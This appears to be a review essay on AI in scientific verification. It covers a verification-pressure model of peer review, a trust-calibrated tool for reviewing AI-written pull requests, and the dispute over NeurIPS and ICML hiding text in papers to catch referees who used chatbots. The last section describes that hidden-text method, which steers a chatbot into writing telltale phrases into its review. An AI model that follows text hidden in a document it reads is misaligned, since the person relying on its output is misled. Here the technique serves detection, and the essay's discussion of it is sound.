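You and colleagues conclude that AI tools should produce evidence for people to weigh, and should not imitate referees' scores. A tool could rerun a paper's code, repeat an experiment with different random starting points, or test whether a small improvement survives a slight change in the data. The paper supports this with a simple model of what happens when claims outnumber the checks that people can carry out. It defines verification pressure as

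Λ = R × C ÷ B

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the effective cost of verifying one, and B is the community's capacity for verification. Reviewers verify every claim if Λ is 1 or less. Otherwise they verify a share q = 1/Λ and judge the rest by cheap signals such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

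ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r is the variance of the errors from cheap signals divided by the variance in true quality.

Suppose claims need four times the available verification capacity and r is 1, so q is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.80. A tool that halves the effort of verification raises q to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.89. In the formula, each score is a blend of verified and unverified judgement. If reviewers instead verify some papers fully and others not at all, the square disappears from the formula and the same tool raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

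In the model, authors divide their effort between being right and looking right, and the reward for looking right grows as verification becomes rarer. If it grows large enough, a self-interested author puts no effort into being right. An AI that only predicts scores could make this worse, because authors could use it to polish papers without anybody verifying more of them.

Some researchers would rather keep AI out of peer review because it could breach confidentiality and introduce hidden bias. You et al. accept that these risks are real but argue that human reviewers cannot keep up with the growing number of claims. That argument depends on how fast claims multiply and how much effort the tools really save, and the model includes no measurements of either.

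*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* applies a similar idea to pull requests that AI agents write. Developers at a workshop voted on which problems with such code were dangerous, and 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. An agent presents risky and trivial lines with the same confidence, so the reviewer cannot tell where to look. Seventeen developers took part in the study, and seven of them returned to help design a tool with three levels:

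1. An overview explains the whole change with diagrams and a guided tour.
2. A file view marks the riskier files and lines, treating code that developers have rarely changed as riskier. An AI "judge" adds red, yellow and green lights for possible faults.
3. A detailed view splits the change into the smallest pieces that still work on their own, so that the reviewer can approve each one separately.

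These warnings are based on the code, so a trusted colleague's risky change gets the same warning as a stranger's. A reviewer can therefore ask about a red line without suggesting that a colleague was careless.

In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort and 67% thought it would help them judge whether AI-written code was trustworthy. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops. They had all watched a demonstration of the tool but had not used it, so the survey measured expectations and is not evidence that the tool helps reviewers find faults. The researchers discarded 54 of the original 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models.

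The design also risks letting the judge's verdict influence the reviewer's own check. The judge is itself a language model, and a reviewer who sees a green light may look no further. The researchers want the tool to present the judge's verdicts as probabilities and leave the decision to the reviewer. Hiding the lights until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion would make the two checks more independent but would save less time.

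### Hidden text in conference papers

People can feel accused by a check even when it applies to everyone. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS banned referees from uploading papers to AI chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. To catch those who did, the organisers hid text in papers that would lead a chatbot to include recognisable phrases in its review. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the resulting dispute.

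Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected to "a trap that presumes bad faith", arguing that it damages the relationship that peer review depends on. He found the hidden text because he sometimes converts papers to another file format, which can make it visible. He first assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. Other referees may have made the same mistake without correcting it. The organisers said they were telling referees who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

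Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own. She called it a poor mechanism that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and said that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

Nihar Shah, who ran a similar test at ICML, defends the method as workable. His test identified hundreds of referees who had used AI against the rules. ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI in reviewing. Shah reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot without effort.

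Those numbers are good evidence that the misuse was real and that referees' promises alone had not prevented it. But Auer's experience shows that the test also harmed honest people. Applying it to everyone did not prevent this social harm, because the organisers concealed the test and aimed it at misconduct. Auditors also rely on surprise, but their clients know in advance that some tests will be unpredictable. A conference could announce that it tests for chatbot use and keep the method secret. That would help some offenders avoid detection, but it would deter others, and a referee who found strange text would have less reason to blame the authors.
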